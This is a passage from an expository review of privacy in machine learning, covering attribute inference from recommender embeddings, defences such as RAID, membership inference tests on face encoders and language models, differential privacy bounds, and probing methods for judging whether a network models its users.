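The attacker uses the same language model to embed each title in a list of candidates, then ranks the titles by their similarity to the embedding under attack. Beková and Alves score the attack by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct title, so a score of 1 means the correct title always came first. With 1,000 films and six language models, the score was 0.95 to 1.00 when the embedded text included the title and 0.78 to 0.92 when it was only a plot description. Rewriting the descriptions without names or titles lowered the score to between 0.12 and 0.17, but an attacker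 who used plot descriptions instead of titles still scored 0.43 to 0.51. The rewritten descriptions also made rating predictions less accurate.

In a further experiment, an attacker who knew a few of a person's film ratings searched for that person in an anonymous table of ratings where only embeddings identified the films. The more ratings the attacker knew, the easier it was to find the person's row, and so their whole rating history. But the pattern of ratings identified the person. The embeddings only revealed which films the ratings were for, as printed titles would have, so the experiment isn't evidence of what user vectors retain.

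### Using one behaviour to predict something else

If user vectors describe people in general, vectors trained on one kind of behaviour should help to predict quite different facts about them. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer from Sequential Behaviors for User Modeling and Recommendation* (2020) introduced PeterRec, a system built on this idea. Its developers first train a network to predict the next item in a person's history of clicks or views, then freeze its weights, insert small trainable modules into the network, and train those modules for a new task. *User-specific Adaptive Fine-tuning for Cross-domain Recommendations* (2021) describes three such tasks: predicting a user's gender, age in ten-year bands, and life status, such as single, married, pregnant or parenting.

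PeterRec scored low in Zhang and Liu's comparison. With labels for 90 per cent of the users, it predicted gender on MovieLens with 73.8 per cent accuracy and age with 37.3 per cent, about two to three points above the majority baselines. On a smaller music dataset, it predicted gender with 61.7 per cent accuracy. An ordinary neural network that used the recommender's film and song embeddings predicted gender equally well on both datasets, so the transfer added nothing measurable. However, MovieLens is small, and a method that relies on large-scale pre-training may do better with more data.

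Predicting whatever a person will click on next is a broad task, so even strong results would be weak evidence that a narrow task produces a broad representation. *One Person, One Model, One World* (2020), which builds on PeterRec, calls representations trained this way "universal rather than specialized". As with Song and Shmatikov's re-purposed networks, PeterRec's accuracy also doesn't show what a probe could read from the original vectors.

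The PeterRec paper speculates that a teenager's viewing history might reveal depression or a tendency to violence, and that parents could be warned. It presents this as a possible future use and does not test it.

### What defences cost

One way to hide an attribute is to make the vectors of different groups indistinguishable. LEACE, described earlier, gives the groups the same average, which defeats only linear probes. Feng and colleagues' method, also called RAID, aims to give them the same distribution. If it succeeded completely, no attacker could do better than guessing.

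1. Train the recommender as usual for a few rounds, so that the vectors begin to reflect taste.
2. Treat each group's vectors as a cloud of points, and compute a target cloud that lies between them. The target stays closer to the larger group, so that fewer vectors have to move far, and it mustn't be so compact that all users look alike.
3. Continue training for good recommendations while pulling each group's cloud towards the target, and recompute the target every few rounds.

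Feng and colleagues compared RAID with three other defences. One adds random noise to the finished vectors, and another, attribute unlearning, edits them to bring the groups closer together. The third is adversarial censoring, as in the experiments on faces and text. The results are average percentage changes, so a fall in balanced accuracy from 75 to 50 would count as 33 per cent. Ranking quality is higher when a held-back item appears nearer the top of a user's recommendations.

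| Defence | Reduction in attacker's balanced accuracy | Loss of ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 19 | 59 |
| Attribute unlearning | 22 | 9 |
| Adversarial censoring | 13 | 15 |
| RAID | 29 | 6 |

*Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021) adds noise to the user data and the training objective instead of the finished vectors, and reports only a minimal loss, so the earlier result for noise doesn't apply to every method that adds it.

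RAID's losses also vary widely around their average of 6 per cent. With the recommender DMF, hiding gender on MovieLens lowered the share of users whose held-back film appeared in the top ten from 10.4 to 8.9 per cent. On Last.fm-360K, it cut the attacker's balanced accuracy from 71 to 49 per cent, while the top-ten share stayed at 10.5 per cent. If censoring is a fair test of need, recommending music in that dataset didn't require the information about gender. The loss on MovieLens is weaker evidence that recommending films does require it.

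Resheff and colleagues had earlier reported that adversarial censoring reduced predictions of gender and age to the level of guessing, with only a small loss in recommendation accuracy. The share of users whose last film was in the top ten recommendations fell from 3.05 to 2.88 per cent, a difference of about ten people out of 6,040. A weaker setting of the same defence produced a larger fall, to 2.76 per cent, so differences of this size are probably noise.

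### When a defence makes the leak worse

Adversarial censoring sometimes made the attributes it was meant to hide easier to predict. At one setting in Resheff and colleagues' experiments, the probe's accuracy rose from 77.8 per cent without censoring to 86.0 per cent for gender, and from 44.9 to 70.3 per cent for age. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on Last.fm-360K, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender rose from 72 to 98 per cent with one of the recommenders.

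The first of these gender scores is higher than the 80 or 81 per cent that the ratings alone allowed, so the extra information must have come from somewhere else, probably the defence itself. To train the opponent, the developers have to supply each user's true gender, and the training then adjusts that user's vector in response. If the training becomes unstable, as Resheff and colleagues suspect happened, it can encode the gender label in that vector. This can't happen to a representation that a fixed encoder computes from a photograph alone.

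### Whether stronger attackers succeed

Feng and colleagues attacked RAID's MovieLens vectors with decision trees, tree ensembles, neural networks of different depths and other standard classifiers. None exceeded about 54 per cent balanced accuracy for gender. They say an attacker using the protected vectors does no better than random guessing, but their results on Last.fm-360K contradict this. With the recommender LightGCN, the attacker still inferred gender with 64 per cent balanced accuracy and age with 48 per cent, compared with 50 and 33 per cent for guessing.

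Very low accuracy doesn't show that gender is hidden either, because an attacker can reverse the classifier's answers. One classifier got only 41 per cent for gender on the protected MovieLens vectors, so reversing its answers would give 59. Strucks and colleagues found an extreme case in the BlurMe defence, which adds fake ratings typical of the other gender to each user's history. With 10 per cent extra ratings, it cut the classifier's accuracy from 80.2 to 2.5 per cent, so an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the answers and be right 97.5 per cent of the time. Rescaling the ratings also defeated most of the protection, leaving the classifier 70 per cent accurate without any reversal.

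These experiments did not include an attack designed specifically against RAID, comparable to Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring. The attackers also see only the user embeddings and some users' attributes, which *LEGO* (2025) describes as the usual assumption in this field. RAID offers no protection against someone who has the ratings, such as the company that runs the recommender. That company must also know its users' gender or age before it can use RAID to hide them.

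## Traces of the people in the training data: membership inference

In matrix factorisation, the trained model contains a vector for each user in the training data and for no one else. A face classifier keeps no separate entry for anyone, and its weights are the combined result of training on thousands of photographs. It therefore raises two separate questions, what its representation of a new photograph reveals about the person in it and what its weights reveal about the people who supplied the training data.

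A network's weights can retain information about people in the training data without its representations revealing personal attributes of people in its inputs, and the reverse is also possible. For example, the weights of an untrained network contain no information about any person, but a probe may still be able to predict someone's race from the network's representation of their photograph.

For the reverse case, suppose a clinic trains a network on the records of its HIV patients to predict how long each will stay in hospital. Everyone in the data has HIV, so representing the infection wouldn't help the network predict, and the records don't have to mention it. But anyone who can show that the clinic used a particular person's record in training learns that the person has HIV.

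### A test between two hypotheses

Membership inference is the attempt to show this. The attacker already has the record, including its label, and uses the trained network to decide between two hypotheses:

- H₀: the record was not in the training data.
- H₁: the record was in the training data.

Researchers first carried out membership inference attacks on medical datasets. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues extended them to machine learning using what they called shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these are imitations of the target network, which the attacker trains with and without particular records to learn how membership changes a network's output.

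A simpler test uses the loss, log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the test counts every record with a loss below some threshold as a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the test was right about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy came from the pictures with the highest losses, which were all non-members.

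The loss test fails because some pictures are easier to classify than others. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 99 per cent for a typical picture of a ship, whether or not that picture was in its training data. For an odd picture of a frog, the probability is 90 per cent if the picture was in the data and 30 per cent if it wasn't. A network that gives 99 per cent for the ship and 90 per cent for the frog has almost certainly trained on the frog, but the test ranks the ship as more likely to have been in the data because its loss is lower.

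Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test therefore judges each record against itself.

1. Train many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the record and half on data that doesn't.
2. Note the probability p that each one gives to the correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
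4. Find the target network's value on both curves, and divide the height of the first curve there by the height of the second.

A large ratio is evidence of membership. The table compares the three methods, in per cent, on networks trained to sort pictures into 10 or 100 classes.

| Test | Accuracy, 10 classes | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy, 100 classes | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
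|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6 | 0.3 | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8 | 8.4 | 82.6 | 27.6 |

The accuracies are fairly close, but only the likelihood-ratio test can identify many members with confidence. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users perfectly and guesses at random about the rest, while the second is right 50.05 per cent of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first severely violates the privacy of the users it identifies.

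False positives matter more because members are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data. A test that correctly flags 60 per cent of members and wrongly flags 40 per cent of non-members would flag 60 members and 3,960 other people. A test that flags 8.4 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 8 members and 10 others. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that measuring risk at a low false-positive rate fits European data protection law, where the standard is whether singling a person out is "reasonably likely".

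The better test can require hundreds of shadow models, which take a lot of computation to train. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a few models to copy the target's behaviour closely, and report better results with less than 5 per cent of the computation.

### From records to people

The tests above concern one record, but a person may have contributed hundreds. He, Gu and Chen (2025), in *RecPS*, score the risk of a single record in a recommender, such as one film rating, as the natural logarithm of the attack's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. They argue that a user's total risk is at most the sum of these scores, though their derivation multiplies probabilities across records as if the records were independent. They report the average as the user's score so that heavy users don't all appear to be at high risk, but an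 average doesn't show how weak evidence from many records adds up.

Suppose a test on one rating is positive for 60 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members. A positive result is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if the rating was in the training data as if it was not, and a negative result is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. With a single rating, the only way to limit false positives to 1 per cent of non-members is to ignore 49 of every 50 positive results at random, which means the test identifies 1.2 per cent of members.

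Suppose that either all of a user's ratings were in the training data or none were, and that the answers are otherwise independent. The attacker can then count the yes answers.

| Ratings | Yeses needed for an accusation | Non-members accused | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | about 1% | about 38% |
| 400 | 224 | about 1% | about 95% |

A typical member with 400 ratings produces 240 yeses and 160 noes. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.2²⁴⁰ × 0.8¹⁶⁰, or about 3,100. These answers are therefore about 3,100 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, although each rating alone provides almost no evidence of membership.

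Pooling also accumulates errors. If a non-member's fondness for popular films makes the test return a false positive 60 per cent of the time, the attacker with 400 ratings will wrongly identify that person as a member 95 per cent of the time.

### Recommenders

This problem affects much of the work on recommenders. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes the first user-level attack, which compares the items a system recommends with those the user has already chosen. If they are similar, the attack classifies the user as a member of the training data. This relies on the assumption that the system has no information about non-members and recommends popular items to them. The survey calls this assumption brittle, because newer systems can also personalise recommendations for people outside the training data. People with similar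 tastes may get similar recommendations even if only one of them was in the training data.

Even where the assumption holds, a successful attack is weak evidence of memorisation. A recommender is supposed to suggest films similar to those a person has watched, so the attack may succeed only because the recommender does this well.

The survey also distinguishes membership inference from attribute inference, which predicts facts such as gender. A system may correctly predict that someone would like a film without having trained on that person's rating of it. To isolate the effect of the rating, researchers would have to compare systems trained with and without it, while accounting for the user's tastes and the film's popularity.

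Recommenders built on language models complicate the definition, because a user's history may be in the prompt instead of the training data. An attack that detects the history in a prompt shows what the system is currently processing, not what its weights retain.

### Face-recognition encoders

Encoders for face recognition offer a cleaner test, since their training treats members differently in a known way. It pulls the embeddings of each training person's photographs together, so members may form tighter clusters than strangers do. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 such networks, varying their size, training objective, number of training people and length of training. They then measured how well four statistics, such as the average similarity between one person's embeddings, separated members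 from people the developers had left out of the same collection. These are the results for the longest training, as AUROC:

| People in the training data | Best single statistic | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The number of people and the length of training explained nearly all the variation in how easily membership could be inferred, while the network's size and the training objective had little effect. Membership was easiest to infer from networks trained on fewer people, which were also the worst at recognising faces, as one would expect from overfitting, where a network fits its training examples much better than new ones.

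Here the attacker infers membership from the representations. A tight cluster of one person's representations shows only that the network probably trained on that person, and doesn't reveal their age or health. The members' photographs also came from the training collection, so the clusters may be tight partly because the network memorized particular pictures rather than a face.

### Language models and the problem of dates

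Language models are harder to attack because they train on huge datasets, often using each text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit any single text. Some researchers nevertheless reported AUROCs of about 0.8. They usually counted texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members.

A membership inference test that compares training texts with later texts may detect only when the texts were written. If the later texts mention a new president or a new phone, a classifier can separate the two groups without using the model. In 2024, Das and colleagues built classifiers of this kind that beat the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks.

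Deciding membership at random fixes this problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, on random halves of a collection of web text, and ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 shadow models per attack. For models trained with one pass over the recommended amount of data, the AUROC was below 0.7 at every model size and 0.553 for the largest. In a separate experiment with a 140-million-weight model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

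Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the official second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with some of the text replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The officially released model served as the comparison.

Their main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. They inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. On average, this single exposure made each token of the inserted document about 2.2 per cent more probable, relative to the partner document. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. With the official model as a reference, the test reached an AUROC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive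 rate of 1 per cent. Without a reference model, no test exceeded an AUROC of 0.566.

Topic mattered as much as date. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became about 4.3 per cent more probable per token, because the model had trained on so many other papers. Inserting a paper itself added only about 2.3 per cent. When they compared 13 unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the pooled test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

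With properly matched non-members, pooling 13 pairs was enough to detect training on a collection 80 per cent of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference model was an earlier public version of the model. A person who has written a dozen posts may therefore be much easier to detect than any one of the posts, but only for someone who has comparable posts from outside the training data and a very similar reference model.

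Repetition makes individual documents easier to detect too. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test caught 6 per cent of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times, though there were only about 100 pairs for each number of repeated copies. Short, formulaic posts were the easiest to detect. When the threshold was set using other posts of the same kind, the test caught 52 per cent of those that appeared once.

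Later training weakens the traces but does not remove them. Documents inserted early had at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of the stage. The further training that turned the model into a chatbot preserved 89 per cent of the remaining average effect.

Larger models are also vulnerable to membership inference. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.774 for Llama 3.1 70B on Asclepius, a dataset of synthetic clinical notes. The best attack in that test identified 12.2 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

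### What a successful attack proves

A well-controlled membership inference attack shows that a network behaves differently because a certain record was in its training data. This is memory of a person only in a narrow sense, since the network need not represent any of the person's traits. For example, a network that has become slightly more confident about one photograph may hold no usable information about the age or mood of the person in it.

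A record's membership in the training data doesn't imply that the network can reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of these would have required about 230,000 attempts. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership as the most general kind of leak, and attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks.

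Overfitting is the usual explanation for why membership inference works. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the likelihood-ratio test works better when a network's loss on new examples is higher relative to its loss on training examples. But this gap is an average and can miss a few exposed people, because unusual examples can leave strong traces even in a network that generalises well. Carlini and colleagues' ten-class network misclassified 10 per cent of new pictures, while another network, trained on a harder collection, misclassified 35 per cent. The first was still easier to attack at very low false-positive rates.

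Membership tests could still help interpret some of the earlier experiments. For example, Song and Shmatikov's age classifier for tweets may have worked partly by recognising authors. It would support this explanation if a user-level test could distinguish authors in the classifier's training data from comparable authors outside it. That result would also suggest that the author information in the representation comes more from memorising particular authors than from learning about people in general.

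### Information in the weights

Achille and Soatto provide a theory of the difference between memorising and learning. They apply the information bottleneck to the weights w and the whole training set D, instead of a representation and its input, and minimise

prediction loss on D + β · I(w;D)

I(w;D) is the information that the weights hold about the training data, and β sets how heavily it counts.

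Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs "yes" or "no" by tossing a fair coin. The labels follow no pattern, so a network that gets every one right must store 1,000 bits about them, or 10,000 bits for 10,000 photographs. If the labels instead follow a rule, such as "yes" for every smiling face, the network needs only enough information to apply the rule, and that amount levels off as the number of photographs grows.

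Achille and Soatto found this pattern in experiments with small images. With random labels, the information needed to fit the data grew in proportion to the number of images, while with real labels it levelled off. When the penalty on I(w;D) reached about the strength their theory predicted, the network abruptly stopped being able to fit the random labels.

For independent records from a known population, the information that the weights hold about each record adds up to at most I(w;D). If the total is 1,000 bits and there are a million records, the average is at most a thousandth of a bit per record. But the information may not be spread evenly, and most of it could concern a few hundred unusual people.

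Achille and Soatto also show that, under their assumptions, adding noise to the weights lowers both the information the weights can hold about the training data and an upper limit on the information a representation can hold about its input. Noise would therefore reduce both memorization of the people in the training data and surplus information about new users. But this connection depends on the noise. In a network with fixed random weights, the weights hold no information about the training data, so I(w;D) is zero, yet the representation can still preserve nearly everything about its input.

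### What differential privacy bounds

Differential privacy replaces the average with a guarantee for every record. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D₀ and D₁ be any two datasets that differ in a single record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much any one record can change the weights and by adding random noise during training.

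The definition directly limits membership inference. If O is the set of trained networks that lead an attacker to declare the record a member, then

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can identify more than 2.7 per cent of members. With ε = 5 the limit is above 100 per cent, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on attacks at that false-positive rate. The same inequality gives a lower bound on ε when an attack's success rate is known. Carlini and colleagues' attack identified 8.4 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so ε must be at least ln(84), or about 4.4, for that training method.

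The guarantee covers whatever the developers count as one record. If each film rating is a record and ε = 0.1, the guarantee for a user with 100 ratings weakens to ε = 10, which is practically worthless. To protect the user, the guarantee must hold for datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in that person's entire history, which usually requires more noise.

Adding noise to protect privacy can make a recommender much less accurate. In one experiment described in a survey by He and colleagues, local differential privacy made attacks on a federated recommender up to 67 per cent less effective but reduced recommendation accuracy by 65 per cent. In a centralised recommender, a 40 per cent reduction in the attack's effectiveness came with a 90 per cent loss of performance.

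Even strong differential privacy in training doesn't limit what a network reveals about the person whose data it is processing, because the noise added in training protects only the people whose records the developers used. For example, a face classifier can learn the contrast between lips and skin from thousands of photographs. This feature hardly depends on any one photograph, so a differentially private method can learn it too, and a probe may then use it to infer the race of someone who was never in the training data. Preventing that would require censoring the representation or adding noise to it.

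## When retained information amounts to a model of the user

Probes and membership tests measure what an outsider can extract from a network, but they don't show what the network does with that information or whether anything inside it represents a person.

A representation contains information about a person if some decoder can extract it, and the network uses that information if its output depends on it. A user model also requires an internal state that stands for the person. A raw photograph is not a model of the person in it, even though a good enough probe could estimate their age from the pixels.

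Inside a network, it is harder to distinguish the information being used from information that is merely present. Suppose the speech recogniser that adjusts its reading of vowels to pitch does so only in its early layers, while its later layers still contain pitch information but don't use it. A probe would find pitch in all of them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a related point about a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory. Someone navigating with the map relies only on the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets.

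The same recogniser is a hard case for distinguishing between using a fact about a person and modelling that person. Pitch differs on average between men and women, so the network uses information that reveals sex. But it doesn't represent the speaker's sex, so it can't be wrong about it. It handles a man with a high voice exactly as it handles a woman with the same pitch, which may be right for recognising vowels.

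### Properties that the task never needed

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether networks retain a property that cannot help with their task. Besides verb tense, described earlier, they examined whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In one type of network, a probe recovered this with 79.5 per cent accuracy after the network was trained on sentence pairs that all had singular subjects, and with 78.6 per cent after it was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. As with tense, the probes did worse when the word representations started out random, but even then their accuracy hardly depended on whether the property could help with the task.

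They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter c at a random position in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it considerably better than chance. Shrinking the representation from 600 numbers to as few as 10 left the network about as good at its task and made c harder to detect, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation. The experiment shows that training can leave irrelevant information in place, but it doesn't show that training put it there, because an untrained network might have preserved c as well.

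### Removing an attribute and watching the task

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by deleting it from the network's representations and measuring how performance on the task changes, as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did in *Amnesic Probing*.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on from every representation.
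3. Repeat with new probes until none beats the majority baseline by more than a point.
4. Pass the edited representations to the rest of the network and measure how its performance changes.

The deletion resembles the linear erasure used to hide attributes of faces, but its aim is to learn about the network. Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of the language model BERT, whose representations contain 768 numbers. BERT's task was to predict each word of a text. Its input included those words, so its accuracy was 94 per cent before any deletion. The last two columns give its accuracy afterwards. All figures except the numbers of directions are percentages.

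| Property | Majority baseline | Probe | Directions deleted | Word accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11 | 76 | 738 | 7 | 12 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13 | 90 | 585 | 12 | 56 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 32 | 92 | 264 | 62 | 90 |
| Kind of name, if any | 86 | 94 | 133 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 59 | 85 | 36 | 94 | 94 |
| End of a phrase | 59 | 83 | 22 | 94 | 94 |

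Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction score by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by about four. BERT therefore uses part of speech, or something closely tied to it, to predict words. The start and end of phrases were easy to read from the same layer, but deleting that information did not lower the score. The first row shows little, because deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

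Elazar and colleagues also report that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the damage done by deletion. This is less convincing, because they compared raw accuracies, and the majority baselines range from 11 to 86 per cent. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe beats its baseline, the rank correlation with the damage is about 0.77. Ranking them by damage also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of deleted directions, with grammatical relations highest and the ends of phrases lowest. Six properties are too few to settle whether probe accuracy and damage are related. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a network can leave readable information unused.

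The phrase boundaries are unused only at BERT's last layer. In another version of the experiment, BERT had to predict missing words, and deleting phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers made its predictions somewhat worse. So phrase boundaries may be an example of information that remains readable after the network stops using it, like pitch in the speech recogniser.

### How interventions can mislead

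Deleting one property usually damages others correlated with it. If researchers delete age from a network that reads X-rays, they may also delete signs of bone loss, which the network could use for diagnosis without representing age. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining the layer that followed. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so deleting those relations had removed something else as well. The check is imperfect because the labels and the retraining can improve performance on their own.

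Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard. An intervention should make probes' predictions of the chosen property less certain while leaving their predictions of every other property roughly unchanged. Nobody can list every other property, so Harding suggests testing those that feature in plausible explanations of the network's behaviour and comparing the side effects with those of random interventions. If two properties are so closely linked that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

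Harding also requires performance to get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is", and researchers delete the information about singular and plural. If "is" and "are" become equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches from "is" to "was", its accuracy may fall just as much, but for a reason unrelated to singular and plural.

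An intervention can also mislead by putting the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose one number in a representation, r, is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the next layer computes 1 − |r|. The result is 0 for everyone, so the output never depends on sex. Deleting the information sets r to 0, which makes the next layer produce 1. If this disrupts the output, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had been using sex. Changing r from 1 to −1 would have avoided this mistake, because the output would have stayed the same. Swapping in values from another real input, called an interchange intervention, is therefore often safer than deletion, though it can still create odd combinations of values.

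Steering has the same weakness. If researchers set r to 10, the next layer produces −9 and the output may change a lot. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that ordinary differences between people do.

Deletion can also fail to show that a model uses a property. The method of Elazar and colleagues removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. When they deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers that followed lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A harmless deletion in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property. This objection largely doesn't apply to the result for phrase boundaries, because only a linear word-prediction step followed the deletion in that experiment.

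### Keeping the evidence or drawing a conclusion

A network can use facts about a person without having an internal state that summarizes them. Suppose a chatbot receives three cues about whether a user is over 60. The first is four times as common among people over 60 as among younger people, the second is three times as common, and the third is half as common. If half of all users are over 60 and the cues are independent within each age group, the odds that this user is over 60 are 4 × 3 × ½ = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. Statisticians call this the posterior, the probability given the evidence.

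One network might store the three cues and weigh them when an answer requires it. Another might calculate the odds for the user's age and store those. A good probe could obtain the 86 per cent from either network, but only the second has a state that represents the user's likely age.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) developed a test for this difference, the functional information bottleneck, in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. As in the original information bottleneck, the ideal state is sufficient and minimal, but here it has to preserve the posterior and as little else about the input as possible. They train one probe to recover the posterior from a hidden layer and another to reconstruct the input, which avoids the problems of estimating mutual information in deterministic networks. If the layer has replaced the evidence with a conclusion, the first probe should succeed and the second should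 fail.

The second probe is needed to avoid what they call the readout fallacy, in which researchers credit a network with a calculation that the decoder performs. Orhan and Ma reported in 2017 that ordinary networks come to represent posteriors. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate a quantity from two cues, froze it, and attached it to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues almost perfectly, apparently because the frozen part had represented how uncertain its estimate was. But a "copycat" network, which passes its inputs through unchanged, would do equally well in place of the frozen one, since the larger network could work everything out from the original cues.

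A network can keep irrelevant detail out of a readout in two ways. In representational compression, the network discards the detail, so no later layer can recover it. In readout compression, the detail survives, but in directions that a suitable linear readout ignores. In the example of the user's age, the first network would keep only the odds of 6 to 1, while the second would keep both the odds and the three cues, in separate directions. Kalburge and Lengyel call the first a strong probabilistic representation and the second a weak one.

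They trained networks on three tasks for which they could calculate the ideal posterior.

- In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond noisily to the same stimulus, and the network estimates the stimulus.
- In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different stimulus, and the network estimates the sum of the two.
- In Kalman filtering, named after a standard tracking method, the network follows a drifting quantity through 40 noisy measurements.

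The strength or noisiness of the signals varied from trial to trial. Training rewarded only accurate estimates. Kalburge and Lengyel compared each trained network with a copycat and with a benchmark they built to hold little more than the posterior.

In the first two tasks, a probe could recover the posterior reasonably well from the trained networks, but the inputs were about as easy to reconstruct as from the copycat. The networks had rearranged the information in their inputs without reducing it to the posterior. This was also true when the test included signal strengths that had not occurred in training, except that the cue-combination network gradually discarded information about its inputs when the signals were stronger than any in training. But it lost part of the posterior too, and then behaved like an estimator that gets the best guess right and assumes the same uncertainty every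 time.

The networks for Kalman filtering had 13 hidden units that carry information from one step to the next. They discarded some of the older measurements, though less thoroughly than the ideal tracker would. The posterior was considerably harder to recover from these networks than from the copycat or the benchmark, and it became harder to recover as training went on. Shrinking the hidden layer to five units, too few to hold all the measurements that matter, did not make the networks form a compact summary.

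Weak probabilistic representations did not appear consistently either. In cue combination, a linear probe could recover the posterior from the trained network, but also from the copycat, because the log posterior is a sum of contributions from the cues and a linear probe can compute that sum itself. In coordinate transformation, a linear probe did better on a layer of the trained network than on the copycat, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was about the same as in untrained networks. In Kalman filtering, there was little sign of a suitable linear readout.

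These networks were small and their tasks simple. Those for the first two tasks had 200 hidden neurons for 100 inputs, so they had ample room to keep all the input information. Kalburge and Lengyel leave open whether other designs or training methods would produce true posteriors. They also used powerful probes to reconstruct the inputs, and information that only such a probe can recover may be of little use to the rest of a network. Still, the study shows that a network can perform well, and a probe can recover the right answer from one of its layers, even when that layer has not computed the answer.

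The strong standard would be too strict for a user model. A chatbot needs the user's words for many other purposes, so it can't discard them once it has inferred the user's age. The weak standard fits better because it allows a summary of the person to exist alongside the words it came from.

### Criteria for a user model

In machine learning, people use "representation" for any list of numbers inside a network, but explanations such as "the model thinks the doctor is a man" need a stricter definition. Philosophers have proposed conditions for one. Harding proposes that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Yetman proposes that it is enough that the state carries information the system can exploit, that exploiting it makes robust behaviour possible, and that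 the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

Together with Kalburge and Lengyel's test, these conditions suggest four criteria for a user model.

| Criterion | A way to test it | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| It combines several cues | See whether different cues with the same implication lead to similar states | A copycat network |
| It stays stable when wording changes | Rephrase the input without changing what it implies about the person | A detector for the word "pension" |
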